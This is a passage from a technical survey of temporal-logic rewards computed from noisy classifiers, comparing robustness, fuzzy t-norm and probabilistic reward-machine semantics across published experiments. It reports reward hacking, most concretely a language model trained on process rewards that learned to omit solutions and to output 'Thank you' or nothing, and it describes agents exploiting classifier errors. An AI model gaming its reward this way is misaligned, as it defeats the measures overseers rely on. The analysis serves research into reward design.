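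"Eventually" creates the opposite problem by rewarding time spent near the goal. Suppose a robot visits the goal at one of five steps and the classifier scores every step perfectly, giving one margin of 0.5 and four of −0.5. SSS gives F goal a value of −0.23 for this robot. A second robot that hovers just outside the goal, with a score of 0.45 at every step, gets −0.05. If both robots also have a perfect hazard margin of 0.5, the full formula gives 0.04 for the robot that reached the goal and 0.17 for the one that did not.

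### Does a training reward need to be sound?

Singh and Saha acknowledge that under summation, strong progress can outweigh a safety violation, but they argue that soundness does not matter in a training reward. A strict specification that is impossible to satisfy may still lead to good behaviour. In their view, an agent could learn the same behaviour from a strict formula with negative values as from a relaxed formula with positive ones.

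This is correct about the sign, because in episodes of fixed length, adding the same constant to every reward does not change which policy is best. But a sound measure also ranks every episode that satisfies the formula above every episode that violates it. The reckless robot example shows that SSS can reverse this order, and adding a constant cannot correct it. SSS guarantees only that its value is positive if all margins are positive, and negative if they are all negative or their sum is negative. If the signs differ and the sum is positive, the value can have either sign.

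One of Singh and Saha's own experiments also counts against the claim that strict and relaxed formulas lead to the same behaviour. They trained a one-legged hopping robot with four different thresholds in its progress requirement. At thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, it stayed upright in all 100 tests and covered distances of 15.9 and 20.7 respectively. At 1 and 2, it failed the safety requirement in every test and covered no distance.

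The paper attributes the failures to the robot jumping too fast. Another possible explanation is that a negative reward at each step gives the robot an incentive to crash early, in which case the sign of the reward does matter.

Their results on the main benchmarks are more favourable. They trained controllers for six simulated robots and tested each with 100 random seeds. The rewards were computed from exact simulator states. The table gives the mean distance covered.

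| Robot | Min | Log-sum-exp | Softmax weighting | Arithmetic-geometric mean | SSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 307.7 | 111.9 | 471.3 | 406.3 | 541.9 |
| Hopper | 12.1 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 12.7 | 17.3 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 0.3 | 38.6 | 40.0 | 85.0 |
| Walker | 8.6 | −0.1 | −4.5 | −0.1 | 18.7 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 2.3 | 7.9 | 18.4 | 26.8 |

SSS covered the most distance with every robot. Five of the robots had a safety requirement, and SSS met it in all 100 tests for four of them and in 99 for the swimmer. Its lead on HalfCheetah is uncertain because a second table in the same paper lists 416.1 for SSS after the same amount of training, which is below the result for softmax weighting.

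Part of the advantage probably comes from compensation itself. The formulas require only a modest speed, such as 0.5 for the hopper. With min, going faster stops raising the reward once the speed margin exceeds the safety margin, while SSS can keep rewarding it. That is useful when the designer wants the robot to run as fast as possible. The safety margin was slightly lower as a result, with an average robustness, measured with min, of 0.59 for the SSS walker and 0.71 for the walker trained on min.

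The comparison also puts log-sum-exp at a disadvantage. Singh and Saha ran it with β = 1, a setting they took from earlier work, but tuned SSS on these benchmarks. With β = 1, the error of log-sum-exp over a 20-step window can reach ln(20), or about 3.0, while the hopper's angle margin cannot exceed 1.

### Sums and minima in process reward models

Language-model training provides a direct test of summing a learned scorer's outputs. A process reward model is a network that scores each step of a written solution, and reinforcement learning normally adds up those scores. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares this sum with a minimum, which treats a solution as only as good as its worst step. The paper implements the minimum by multiplying each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), with T = 0.1, so the result is a softmax-weighted average that approximates the minimum.

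They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. The scorer gave high marks to steps in which the model thought about the problem without solving it, so the model learned to write those steps and leave out the solution.

With the minimum, accuracy reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on checked final answers. But reward hacking still appeared at about step 270, as it did at some point in every run that relied on the process scores alone. The model began to write replies such as "Thank you", or nothing at all, and the scorer rated them highly because it scored each step without information about whether more would follow. A minimum over steps resembles "always, this step is correct", so a reply with no real steps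 has almost nothing that can fail. The cleaning robot avoids failure in a similar way when it looks away from the spill.

Adding correct answers for about a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised accuracy to 53.3%. But in a run with a different model and doubled process scores, training still collapsed by step 365, after the answer checker began accepting long, repetitive solutions at step 361.

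These results favour a minimum over a sum, but not necessarily over an average. Unlike an average, a sum can grow with every extra high-scoring step. An average would still let high-scoring steps make up for a wrong one, though.

High process scores can also compensate for a poor final result. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent on a weighted combination of process and outcome rewards. After update 30, the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. Late in training, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Lowering the weight on process scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem.

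### A pooled reward for video questions

In *Incentivizing Vision Language Models to Search for Long Video Question Answering*, Goel, Sharan and colleagues (2026) average over a formula's predicates and discard the rest of the formula. Their agent answers a question about a long video by searching for short clips. Before training, a language model turns each question and its correct answer into a temporal-logic formula. For a question about what a woman adds to a bowl after the water and yogurt, the predicates are "woman", "pours water", "spoons yogurt" and "adds strawberry".

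A video classifier then checks whether each predicate appears in any retrieved clip, and the evidence reward is the fraction of predicates that do. The reward is therefore an average of separate "eventually" statements. The formula's temporal order deliberately does not affect it, because the agent may search for a later event first. An agent that finds the first three predicates but misses the strawberry gets 0.75, even though the strawberry is the answer.

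The total reward limits how far this can go:

0.7 × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.3 × (share of predicates found)

A wrong answer can earn at most 0.3 and a correct one earns at least 0.7, so no amount of evidence can make up for a wrong answer. A designer can do the same with a temporal-logic reward by keeping the total partial credit smaller than the reward for satisfying the formula. This protects the ranking only if the verdict on the formula is reliable, as the answer key is here.

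Goel and colleagues compared this reward with one based on the answer alone. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on the first attempt.

| Benchmark | Answer only | Answer and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LongVideoBench | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Video-MME | 59.3 | 61.4 |
| MLVU | 66.7 | 67.9 |
| LVBench (outside the training domain) | 40.0 | 38.8 |
| CGBench-mini (outside the training domain) | 33.2 | 32.3 |

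The evidence reward helped slightly on the first three and hurt slightly on the other two. Goel and colleagues attribute the losses to search phrases that had become too specific to the training videos. The same network, ViCLIP, ranks clips for the search tool and detects predicates for the reward, so an error in one may be repeated in the other. If it mistakes a jar of jam for strawberries, the search may return that clip and the reward may then count it as evidence. The experiments did not measure how often this happened.

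## Fuzzy truth values

A classifier's probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a designer can use them as truth values in fuzzy logic without a threshold or a margin. Fuzzy logic gives every formula a degree of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true) and replaces "not", "and" and "or" with fixed functions of those degrees, such as 1 − p for "not p".

The function for "and" is called a t-norm. The order and grouping of its inputs must not affect the result, raising an input must never lower the result, and combining a number with 1 must return that number. The three main t-norms are Gödel, product and Łukasiewicz. Each has a matching "or", in which the degree of "p or q" is 1 minus the degree of "not p and not q".

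*Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) extends all three to finite traces. "Always" combines the truth values across the steps with "and", and "eventually" combines them with "or".

| Formula | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | min(p, q) | pq | max(0, p + q − 1) |
| p or q | max(p, q) | p + q − pq | min(1, p + q) |
| always p | min(p₁, …, pₙ) | p₁ × … × pₙ | max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) |
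| eventually p | max(p₁, …, pₙ) | 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ) | min(1, Σpᵢ) |

In the running example, these rules give the following values:

| Part of the formula | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| F goal, first version | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1 |
| F goal, second version | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| G ¬hazard, both versions | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| whole formula, first version | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
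| whole formula, second version | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

With a perfect classifier, the value would be 0 under all three semantics, because the robot never reaches the goal. Lowering one goal score by 0.15 lowers the reward by 0.15 under Gödel, 0.10 under Łukasiewicz and 0.05 under product. None of them jumps from 1 to 0 as Boolean satisfaction does. But in the second version, all three give the failed episode a reward of about 0.4, while Boolean satisfaction correctly gives it 0.

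The Gödel values are the earlier robustness values (0.10 and −0.05) plus 0.5. The same offset applies to every formula when the margin is the score minus 0.5, so the upward bias from noise, the masking and the exploits of min and max all carry over. Soundness also carries over, with a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0. The other two t-norms have no such threshold. In the second version, both give F goal a value well above 0.5, although no goal score is higher than 0.45.

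### How much error each t-norm lets through

Under Gödel semantics, the value of a formula is off by at most the largest single error in the scores. The argument about min and max is the same as for robustness.

For product, let a and b be the computed inputs to "and", and a′ and b′ the true ones. Then

ab − a′b′ = a(b − b′) + b′(a − a′)

Since a and b′ are at most 1, the error in the result is at most the error in a plus the error in b. The Łukasiewicz "and" has the same limit, because the error in p + q − 1 is at most the sum of the errors in p and q, and replacing negative values with 0 never moves two numbers further apart. "Not" leaves the size of an error unchanged, and "or" is built from "not" and "and". Working outwards from the predicates, each part of a formula is therefore off by at most the sum of the errors in the scores it uses. If the formula uses each score once, its total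 error is at most the sum of all the scores' errors.

The running example's formula uses each score once. In the first version, the largest error is 0.60 and the ten errors add up to 1.55. The resulting error in the reward is 0.60 for Gödel, 0.44 for product and 0.50 for Łukasiewicz. Gödel has the best guarantee but does worst here because it passes the false positive's full error on to the reward. With the other two, false hazard scores lower the reward and false goal scores raise it, so the errors partly cancel.

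A formula with nested operators can use the same score many times. In G(red light → F stopped), the "stopped" score at step 5 contributes to "eventually stopped" at each of the first five steps, so the product and Łukasiewicz limits include its error five times. Repetition does not affect the Gödel limit.

Small errors add up over long episodes because they all have the same sign. A score cannot fall below 0, so if the robot is never at the goal, every error in the goal score is upward. Suppose the classifier gives a goal score of 0.05 at every step:

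| Steps | "Eventually", Gödel | "Eventually", product | "Eventually", Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1 |

If the classifier is 95% sure at each step that the robot is not at the goal, Łukasiewicz semantics still makes "eventually at the goal" completely true after 20 steps. "Always" falls to 0 in the same way. With hazard scores that average 0.10, as in the running example, a safe ten-step episode gets a reward of 0 for G ¬hazard.

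An agent can exploit this without producing a confident false positive. Suppose one robot visits the goal for a single step, and its goal score is 0.90 there and 0 elsewhere. It earns 0.90 for F goal under all three t-norms. Another robot waits at a spot where the score is 0.10. It earns more than the first robot after ten steps under Łukasiewicz and after 22 steps under product, but never earns more than 0.10 under Gödel. Gödel is the most exposed to a single high false score, while the other two are also exposed to many low ones.

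### Why a degree of truth is not a probability

A degree of truth describes how far a statement applies, even when nothing is uncertain. If a glass is 60% full, "the glass is full" might be true to degree 0.6, and measuring the water again would not change that. A classifier's score of 0.60 for "the robot is at the goal" reflects uncertainty instead, because the robot is either there or not, and a better camera would move the score towards 0 or 1.

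Fuzzy truth values and probabilities also combine differently. If p has a probability of 0.5, then "p and p" has a probability of 0.5, but "p and not p" has a probability of 0. The inputs to "and" are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so no fixed function of the inputs, such as those fuzzy logic uses, can return the right probability both times.

| Formula, with p = 0.5 | Probability | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
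|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and p | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| p and not p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Under Gödel semantics, a contradiction can be half true. An agent rewarded for F(held ∧ ¬held) could earn 0.5 by finding a camera angle from which the classifier outputs 0.5 for whether the agent is holding the cup. No designer would write that formula deliberately, but a long specification can contain less obvious conflicts. The agent may then earn the most reward by making the classifier's output uncertain.

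The product value equals the probability of satisfaction if the scores are correct probabilities, the events they describe are independent, and the formula uses each score once. The running example meets the last condition. If it also met the other two, there would be a 44% chance that the robot in the first version had completed the task. Independence is the least plausible condition for a robot, because its position at one step largely determines where it can be at the next.

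### Equivalent formulas with different rewards

In ordinary temporal logic, the same requirement can often be written in several ways. Andreoni and colleagues checked which of the standard equivalences hold under each t-norm. Some hold under all three, including the equivalence of "eventually φ" with "true until φ" and of "always φ" with "not eventually not φ". Gödel is the only t-norm of the three under which all the standard equivalences hold.

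One equivalence that fails under the product and Łukasiewicz functions involves "weak until" (W). φ W ψ requires φ to hold until ψ does, but allows ψ never to happen if φ holds throughout. It is normally equivalent to (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. The proof relies on replacing "p and (q or r)" with "(p and q) or (p and r)", which is valid for min and max but not for the other two.

A manufacturing rule might require that a product not be packaged until someone has inspected it. With the numbers from the paper's counterexample, a two-step episode has scores of 0.5 and 0.4 for "not packaging" and 0.6 and 0.7 for "inspected".

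| Way of writing the rule | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬packaging W inspected | 0.6 | 0.764 | 1 |
| (¬packaging U inspected) ∨ G ¬packaging | 0.6 | 0.792 | 0.8 |

The longer version contains "not packaging" twice, so the product rules count the same evidence twice. The shorter version uses each score once when computed one step at a time. If the scores were independent and correct, 0.764 would be the true probability and 0.792 would be too high.

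The difference can change which episode earns more. Suppose another episode in which the classifier gives packaging a score of 1 and "inspected" a score of 0.77 at step 1. The product value is 0.77 for both versions of the rule, so this episode earns more than the earlier one if the designer writes the rule with W, and less if the designer writes it out. Two agents trained on supposedly identical specifications could therefore learn different behaviour.

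Adding a second copy of G ¬hazard to the running example's formula does not change its meaning, but in the first version it lowers the product value from 0.44 to 0.26 and the Łukasiewicz value from 0.50 to 0. With either t-norm, a designer therefore has to treat the exact wording of the formula as part of the reward, because software that simplifies the formula before computing the reward can change the result. Tests with perfect labels would not reveal this, because all three t-norms agree with ordinary logic when every score is 0 or 1.

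### Experiments with image sequences

Several experiments have compared fuzzy rules with systems that compute the exact probability of satisfaction. In all of them, the main task is to train a classifier to recognize individual images, using sequences labeled only by whether the whole sequence satisfies a known formula. The training algorithm adjusts the classifier using the gradient of the formula's value.

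Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt (2024), in *NeSyA*, used noisy pictures of emojis that stood for facts such as "the driver is tired" or "the road is blocked". They wrote three temporal patterns of increasing complexity. For each pattern, they generated 100 sequences that satisfied it and 100 that did not, plus an equally large test set. Their system was an automaton, similar to a reward machine, that kept a probability for each of its states. They compared it with an automaton that kept a fuzzy truth value for each state, using the product rules. The table shows each system's accuracy on the test sequences, averaged over five runs. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

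| Sequence length | Automaton | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | probabilistic | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 10 | fuzzy | 91% | 70% | 78% |
| 20 | probabilistic | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| 20 | fuzzy | 77% | 69% | 70% |
| 30 | probabilistic | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| 30 | fuzzy | 98% | 55% | 50% |

This result probably reflects the training loss more than the fuzzy rules. Manginas and colleagues had used the original code for the fuzzy automaton with minimal changes. Andreoni and colleagues later compared the original automaton with a version that used a standard training loss and rescaled state values. On one of their hardest sets of formulas, the original classified 22.0% of the images correctly and the modified version 91.5%, slightly more than the probabilistic automaton's 88.4%. They found that the training loss explained most of the improvement.

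Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), in *DeepDFA*, also found an advantage for probabilities. They took 20 formulas common in business process modelling and represented true and false with images of handwritten ones and zeros. The systems trained on sequences of up to five images and were tested on sequences of 10 and 15. The new probabilistic automaton clearly beat the fuzzy one and slightly beat the probabilistic one from Manginas and colleagues. The averages cover only the seven runs out of ten with the best training accuracy, so they don't show how often each system failed to learn. On surveillance videos of people meeting and walking together, the two probabilistic systems tied, with a best average score of 0.85 out of 1. That test did not include the fuzzy automaton.

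Umili and colleagues also trained agents in a grid world, where they had to visit certain objects and avoid others. The agents had to learn which observations corresponded to which objects. But they received the environment's true reward, and the learned classifier only helped track their progress. When the true reward also reflected partial progress, they did nearly as well as agents with perfect labels.

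#### Three t-norms compared

Andreoni and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the t-norms. Each formula joined one to four temporal rules with "and", and each rule added two kinds of image for the classifier to tell apart. The images showed handwritten digits or clothing, in sequences of 2 to 10 steps. For each setting, the team generated 1,000 sequences, used 800 for training, and repeated the training ten times. The table gives the percentage of images the classifier identified correctly.

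| Rules in the formula | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 94.9 |
| 2 | 62.2 | 97.7 | 64.0 |
| 3 | 32.1 | 93.3 | 49.2 |
| 4 | 19.9 | 89.2 | 37.6 |

Gradients explain the pattern. Under product, nearly every score affects the formula's value, so training can correct nearly all of them. Under Gödel, only one score determines the value, so training can correct only that one. Under Łukasiewicz, "always" over n steps is 0 and has no gradient unless the scores average more than (n − 1)/n. For ten scores drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the chance of exceeding that average is about one in 3.6 million.

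The product rules were also about as accurate as a probabilistic automaton, which computes exact probabilities. With up to three rules, the two systems were usually within half a percentage point of each other. With a more complex formula and sequences of 200 steps, the product rules classified 94.7% of the sequences correctly and the automaton 92.9%. The logic part of the computation took 1.6 seconds per pass through the data with the product rules and 32.6 seconds with the automaton.

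The design of the test favours the product rules, however, because the researchers chose each image independently of the ones before it. Multiplying scores makes sense only under that condition, and consecutive frames from a robot's camera are far from independent.

#### What carries over to rewards

Product's gradient advantage does not transfer directly to reinforcement learning. A standard algorithm uses the reward as a number to adjust the policy, without differentiating through the formula, and the classifier usually stays fixed.

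The problematic flat regions do carry over. If a Łukasiewicz "always" is stuck at 0, an agent may halve its hazard scores and still get the same reward. Gödel rewards also have flat regions, because of the masking described for min and max. Product avoids both problems, but over long episodes its "always" can become so small that improvements barely change the reward.

The experiments also show that a correct verdict is weak evidence of correct predicates. With four rules, the Gödel system correctly classified only 19.9% of the images but 86.2% of the sequences. A recurrent network with no logic scored about 85% on the sequences. A designer who checks a reward only by comparing its verdicts with the true outcomes could therefore miss a classifier that mislabels most of its inputs. None of the test sequences came from an agent trying to earn a reward, so the results don't show how easily an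 agent could exploit each t-norm.

### Agents trained on fuzzy rewards

In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2026) trained agents on fuzzy truth values. They used the Gödel rules and designed a quantitative reward monitor, which computes the value of a formula during the episode. The monitor resembles a reward machine but also has registers that store numbers. For "eventually at the goal", a register holds the highest goal score so far, and for "always balanced", another holds the lowest balance score. After every step, the monitor updates its registers and gives the agent a reward equal to the formula's current value multiplied by a weight. The number of states and transitions grows only in proportion to the length of the formula.

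Once the agent violates a safety formula, the monitor gives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the episode and blocks the rewards from all other formulas. A high score on the goal therefore cannot make up for a collision, as it can when scores are averaged.

Their predicates were not noisy. They defined them by hand from the agent's observations and actions, with no learned classifier. In the cart-pole task, for example, the degree to which the pole is balanced is

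(0.209 − |angle|) / 0.209

with the angle in radians, and 0 beyond that limit. A pole leaning by 0.1 radians is balanced to degree 0.52. This is a true degree of truth, since the angle is known exactly.

They compared the monitor with a Boolean version and with the usual hand-written reward in each of 12 environments. The measure was task completion at the end of an episode, averaged over all of training, so fast learning and a good final policy both raise the score. The table shows six of the environments.

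| Environment | Hand-written reward | Boolean monitor | Fuzzy monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The fuzzy monitor beat the Boolean one in 11 of the 12 environments, though by less than three percentage points in six of them. It beat the hand-written reward in three environments. The measure, task completion, may slightly favour the fuzzy monitor. In the cart-pole task, for instance, task completion is the average of the same two graded predicates that the monitor uses.

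The large gains came in tasks such as swinging up a pendulum, where partial credit helps most because an agent rarely succeeds by chance. The exception was Frozen Lake, a grid world with holes in the ice. Adalat and Belardinelli note that in small grid worlds, a distance to the goal can mislead the agent into poor areas because it ignores obstacles. This error comes from what the predicate measures rather than from noise, but it has the same effect as a classifier that gives middling scores to the wrong scenes.

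If a classifier replaced the exact predicates, an early false positive would keep adding reward at later steps, as it does whenever the reward at each step is the value so far. The safety rule would also need a threshold, because a classifier's score is almost never exactly 0. With a threshold, a single false alarm would be as permanent as in a Boolean reward machine.

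## Probability of satisfaction computed through a reward machine

Adding a second copy of G ¬hazard to the running example's formula lowered its product value from 0.44 to 0.26, because the product rules counted the same hazard scores twice. A reward machine avoids this double counting because the longer and shorter formulas are true of the same episodes, so they translate into machines that behave identically. Both formulas have a 0.44 probability of satisfaction if the scores are independent. A program computes this probability by keeping a belief over machine states (a probability for each state the machine might be in) and updating it at every step.

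Parac and colleagues use this belief to reward an agent and to tell it how far the task has progressed. Their method, Prob-IRM, also learns the reward machine from noisy labels.

### From a sensor reading to a belief

The computation starts with the posteriors (updated probabilities) from Bayes' rule. For the 99% accurate coffee sensor, the posterior is 0.65 when the sensor fires and 0.0002 when it stays silent. The office occupies one cell and coffee occupies two, so an equally accurate office sensor gives a posterior of only 0.48 when it fires, which makes an office alarm slightly more likely to be false than true.

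The program then works out the probability of each possible label. If qₚ is the posterior for predicate p, the probability of label L is

P(L) = (product of qₚ for every p in L) × (product of 1 − qₚ for every p not in L)

This assumes that each predicate depends only on its own sensor reading. With n predicates there are 2ⁿ possible labels, so ten predicates give 1,024.

Each label would move the machine from its current state u to some next state u′. The new belief in u′ adds up all the ways of getting there:

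new belief in u′ = Σ (old belief in u) × P(L), over every u and L that lead to u′

Suppose the robot starts next to a coffee machine with both sensors silent, so the belief in "no coffee yet" is 0.9998. It moves onto the coffee machine's cell and the coffee sensor fires. The belief is now 0.35 in "no coffee yet", 0.65 in "carrying coffee" and 0.0001 in "delivered". The agent receives these numbers along with its position, so it can learn to wait for another reading before it sets off for the office.

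In the running example, the classifier's scores are already probabilities. The machine for F goal ∧ G ¬hazard has three states, and the first version of the episode gives these beliefs, rounded to two decimals:

| After step | Neither seen | Goal seen, no hazard | Hazard seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
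| 5 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The false positive at step 4 moves much of the belief to "goal seen", whereas a threshold would move all of it. In the second version, the final belief in "goal seen, no hazard" is 0.39.

### From a belief to a reward

Prob-IRM assumes a machine that pays 1 on entering an accepting state, −1 on entering a rejecting state and 0 otherwise. The machine cannot leave either state. When its state is uncertain, the natural reward for a step is the expected payment:

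(probability of entering the accepting state at this step) − (probability of entering the rejecting state at this step)

Because the accepting state has no exit, the belief in it after a step is the belief before the step plus the probability of entering it during the step. The probability of entering is therefore the change in belief. The same holds for the rejecting state, so the reward for a step is

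(change in belief in the accepting state) − (change in belief in the rejecting state)

Over an episode, these changes add up to the final belief in acceptance minus the final belief in rejection, less the same difference at the start.

In the coffee task, suppose the robot then goes from the coffee machine to the office and the office sensor fires. The belief in "delivered" rises by about 0.65 × 0.48 = 0.31. A robot that completes the task with two correct alarms therefore receives less than a third of the full reward, because the belief accounts for the chance that either alarm was false.

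The running example needs a small change because a hazard can still take the machine out of "goal seen". If the reward at each step is the change in belief in that state, the rewards are 0.05, 0.08, 0.06, 0.26 and −0.01, which add up to 0.44. Parac and Ardon generalise this to machines with any rewards, including machines for tasks that repeat. Their program estimates the total reward the machine has given so far, averaged over its possible histories, and gives the agent the change in this estimate after each step.

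#### The shaping reward

An agent may have to complete several subgoals before the belief in acceptance rises noticeably. Prob-IRM therefore adds a shaping reward, an extra payment for apparent progress. Each machine state u has a potential

Φ(u) = (number of machine states) − (fewest transitions from u to acceptance)

The potential of a belief is the average of Φ over the states, weighted by the belief. At each step the agent receives an added reward equal to the new potential times γ, minus the old potential. Like the added reward that Bacchiani analysed, this normally leaves the best policies unchanged, but if episodes end, the potential must also be 0 once the episode is over.

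In an example from the paper, the belief about a four-state machine's current state goes from certainty in "no coffee yet" to an even split between "carrying coffee" and "delivered". The potentials of these three states are 3, 3 and 4, so with γ = 0.9 the shaping reward is 0.9 × 3.5 − 3 = 0.15. The first two potentials are equal because a label containing both coffee and office takes this machine straight to acceptance, so collecting the coffee earns no bonus of its own.

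A false alarm that moves the belief towards acceptance earns the same bonus as a real event. The rejecting state causes a different problem. Acceptance can't be reached from it, so its distance to acceptance is infinite, and the program replaces that distance with a large number. If that gave the rejecting state a potential of −100, a 0.02 rise in the belief that the machine is in that state would reduce the agent's reward by about 2, which is twice the reward for delivering the coffee. Small errors in a hazard score could then outweigh the reward for the task.

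### Less variance, the same bias

Suppose a program draws a random label for each predicate at each step, using the classifier's scores as the probabilities. In the running example, it would label the goal as reached at step 4 in 60% of draws. It then runs the ordinary reward machine on those labels and gives a reward of 1 or 0. If it repeats this many times for the same episode, the average reward approaches 0.44.

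The belief update computes the exact probability that independently drawn labels would leave the machine in each state, so the satisfaction probability equals the expected Boolean reward under those draws. A single draw gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.44, so its standard deviation is √(0.44 × 0.56) ≈ 0.50. The average of 100 draws would have a standard deviation of 0.05. The belief-based reward is 0.44 every time, which removes this source of variance.

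The robot never reached the goal, so the correct reward is 0. The belief-based reward is always wrong by 0.44, which is also the single draw's average error. More computation cannot reduce this error, because it comes from the scores.

Thresholded labels are a different case because thresholding is deterministic. It gives a reward of 1 in the first version of the episode and 0 in the second. Replacing the threshold with a belief changes the reward from 1 to 0.44 in the first version, which is closer to the truth, and from 0 to 0.39 in the second, which is further from it.

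The bias can also build up over time. Suppose a robot never goes near a coffee machine, and its 99% accurate sensor makes independent errors. If the reward machine treats every alarm as correct, it has a 63% chance of wrongly reaching "carrying coffee" within 100 steps. Using Bayesian posteriors reduces this error but doesn't remove it. Each false alarm then moves only 65% of the remaining belief to "carrying coffee", and the average belief in that state after 100 steps is 49%.

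Bayes' rule does not prevent this because the prior of 2/108 assumes the robot is equally likely to be in any cell. If the robot stays away from the coffee, every alarm is false. If the probabilities were right for the episodes the agent produces, the average reward would equal the share of episodes that satisfy the formula, and there would be no bias. This equality also requires the evidence at different steps to be independent, which it is not when a classifier repeats the same mistake.

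### Uncertain labels and random outcomes

A probability of 0.44 can describe two different robots. One has perfect sensors but slippery wheels. It completes the task in 44% of its episodes and receives a reward of 1 in those and 0 in the rest. The other drives the same route every time and never reaches the goal, but the classifier gives it the scores from the running example, so it receives a reward of 0.44 in every episode.

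Both robots have the same expected return, so a standard learning algorithm ranks them equally. But better wheels would help only the robot that slips, while a better camera would lower only the other robot's reward. That other robot may also be able to raise its reward by changing what the camera records.

Much of the older work on probability in temporal logic concerns random outcomes. Yoo and Belta (2015), in *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, note that the usual probabilistic logics assume a system moves unpredictably but its position afterwards is known exactly. Their own logic is for a drone that searches for targets. The drone's position is known, but the targets' positions can only be estimated from a noisy camera.

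Multiplying the probabilities of a formula's parts gives the wrong probability of satisfaction when the parts share evidence. Suppose an event has an independent 20% chance of happening at each of five steps, and a formula requires it to happen at least once in steps 1 to 4 and at least once in steps 2 to 5. Each requirement has a 59% chance of being met, and multiplying gives 35%. The correct answer is 51%, because a single event at step 2, 3 or 4 meets both requirements. A reward machine gives the correct answer because its state records how long ago the event last happened.

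#### A confidence threshold on each predicate

*Safe Control under Uncertainty* (Sadigh and Kapoor, 2015) uses a different logic that is also called probabilistic signal temporal logic. A predicate counts as true only if its probability exceeds a required confidence, 1 − ε, which the designer can set separately for each predicate and step. Ordinary Boolean logic then combines the results. In the running example, a required confidence of 0.9 makes F goal false in both versions, since no goal score exceeds 0.60.

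Negation is unusual here because "not hazard" must itself reach the 0.9 confidence threshold. If the hazard has a probability of 0.20, "not hazard" has a probability of only 0.80, so neither reaches the threshold and G ¬hazard fails at that step. This gives some protection against an agent that looks away from a hazard, provided the classifier becomes less certain when its view is blocked. If the classifier instead gives "not hazard" a high probability, as in the spill example, the agent still gets its reward.

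Even if "not hazard" meets the required confidence at every step, small chances of error add up over a long episode, as they do with Boolean labels.

Sadigh and Kapoor designed their logic for planning the movements of drones and cars, not for rewarding a learning agent. They attribute the uncertainty to the classifier rather than to the vehicle's dynamics. The classifier can keep learning, so a predicate's probability can change as new data arrive.

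### Prob-IRM in experiments

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM and tested it in grid worlds. The 2026 version adds neural-network policies and a task with continuous movement.

Prob-IRM starts with a machine that neither accepts nor rejects anything. After each episode, it draws ten possible label sequences from the posteriors. ILASP, a logic-learning program, then searches for a machine that explains most of these sequences without becoming too complex. The method learns a new machine when the final beliefs differ too much, on average, from what happened in the episodes.

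That comparison requires knowing each episode's true outcome. Prob-IRM assumes that the environment reports with certainty whether an episode ended in success, failure or neither. In practice, a human supervisor might provide this report. The assumption removes a large part of the problem, because a designer who can check every outcome could reward it directly. The agents trained on the belief-based reward, but their episodes ended when the task was really complete, and the machine that produced the reward had been fitted to true outcomes.

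#### Tasks and noise

Three of the tasks are in the office grid: deliver coffee, deliver coffee and mail, and visit four locations in order. The other three are in WaterWorld, where the agent floats among twelve moving balls of six colours and must touch balls of certain colours. Some tasks fix the order completely. In another, the agent must touch red before green but can touch blue at any time.

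The main tests used sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Confidence is the posterior probability that the event is present when the sensor fires, so at 0.8 one detection in five is false. With two coffee cells among 108, a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a sensor that is right about 99.5% of the time. Only the sensor for the first event in a task was noisy, except in the coffee-and-mail task, where the sensors for both items were noisy.

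Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with ISA, a baseline that treats every label as correct, and with a recurrent neural network, which has memory but no reward machine. They also trained agents with a correct, hand-built reward machine and the same belief update.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | succeeds at all noise levels | much worse with noise | never succeeds consistently |
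| Coffee and mail | succeeds at all noise levels | much worse with noise | fails |
| Four locations | succeeds at 1.0 and 0.9, weaker at 0.8 | fails with noise | fails |
| Red, green, blue | succeeds at all noise levels | much worse with noise | learns much more slowly |
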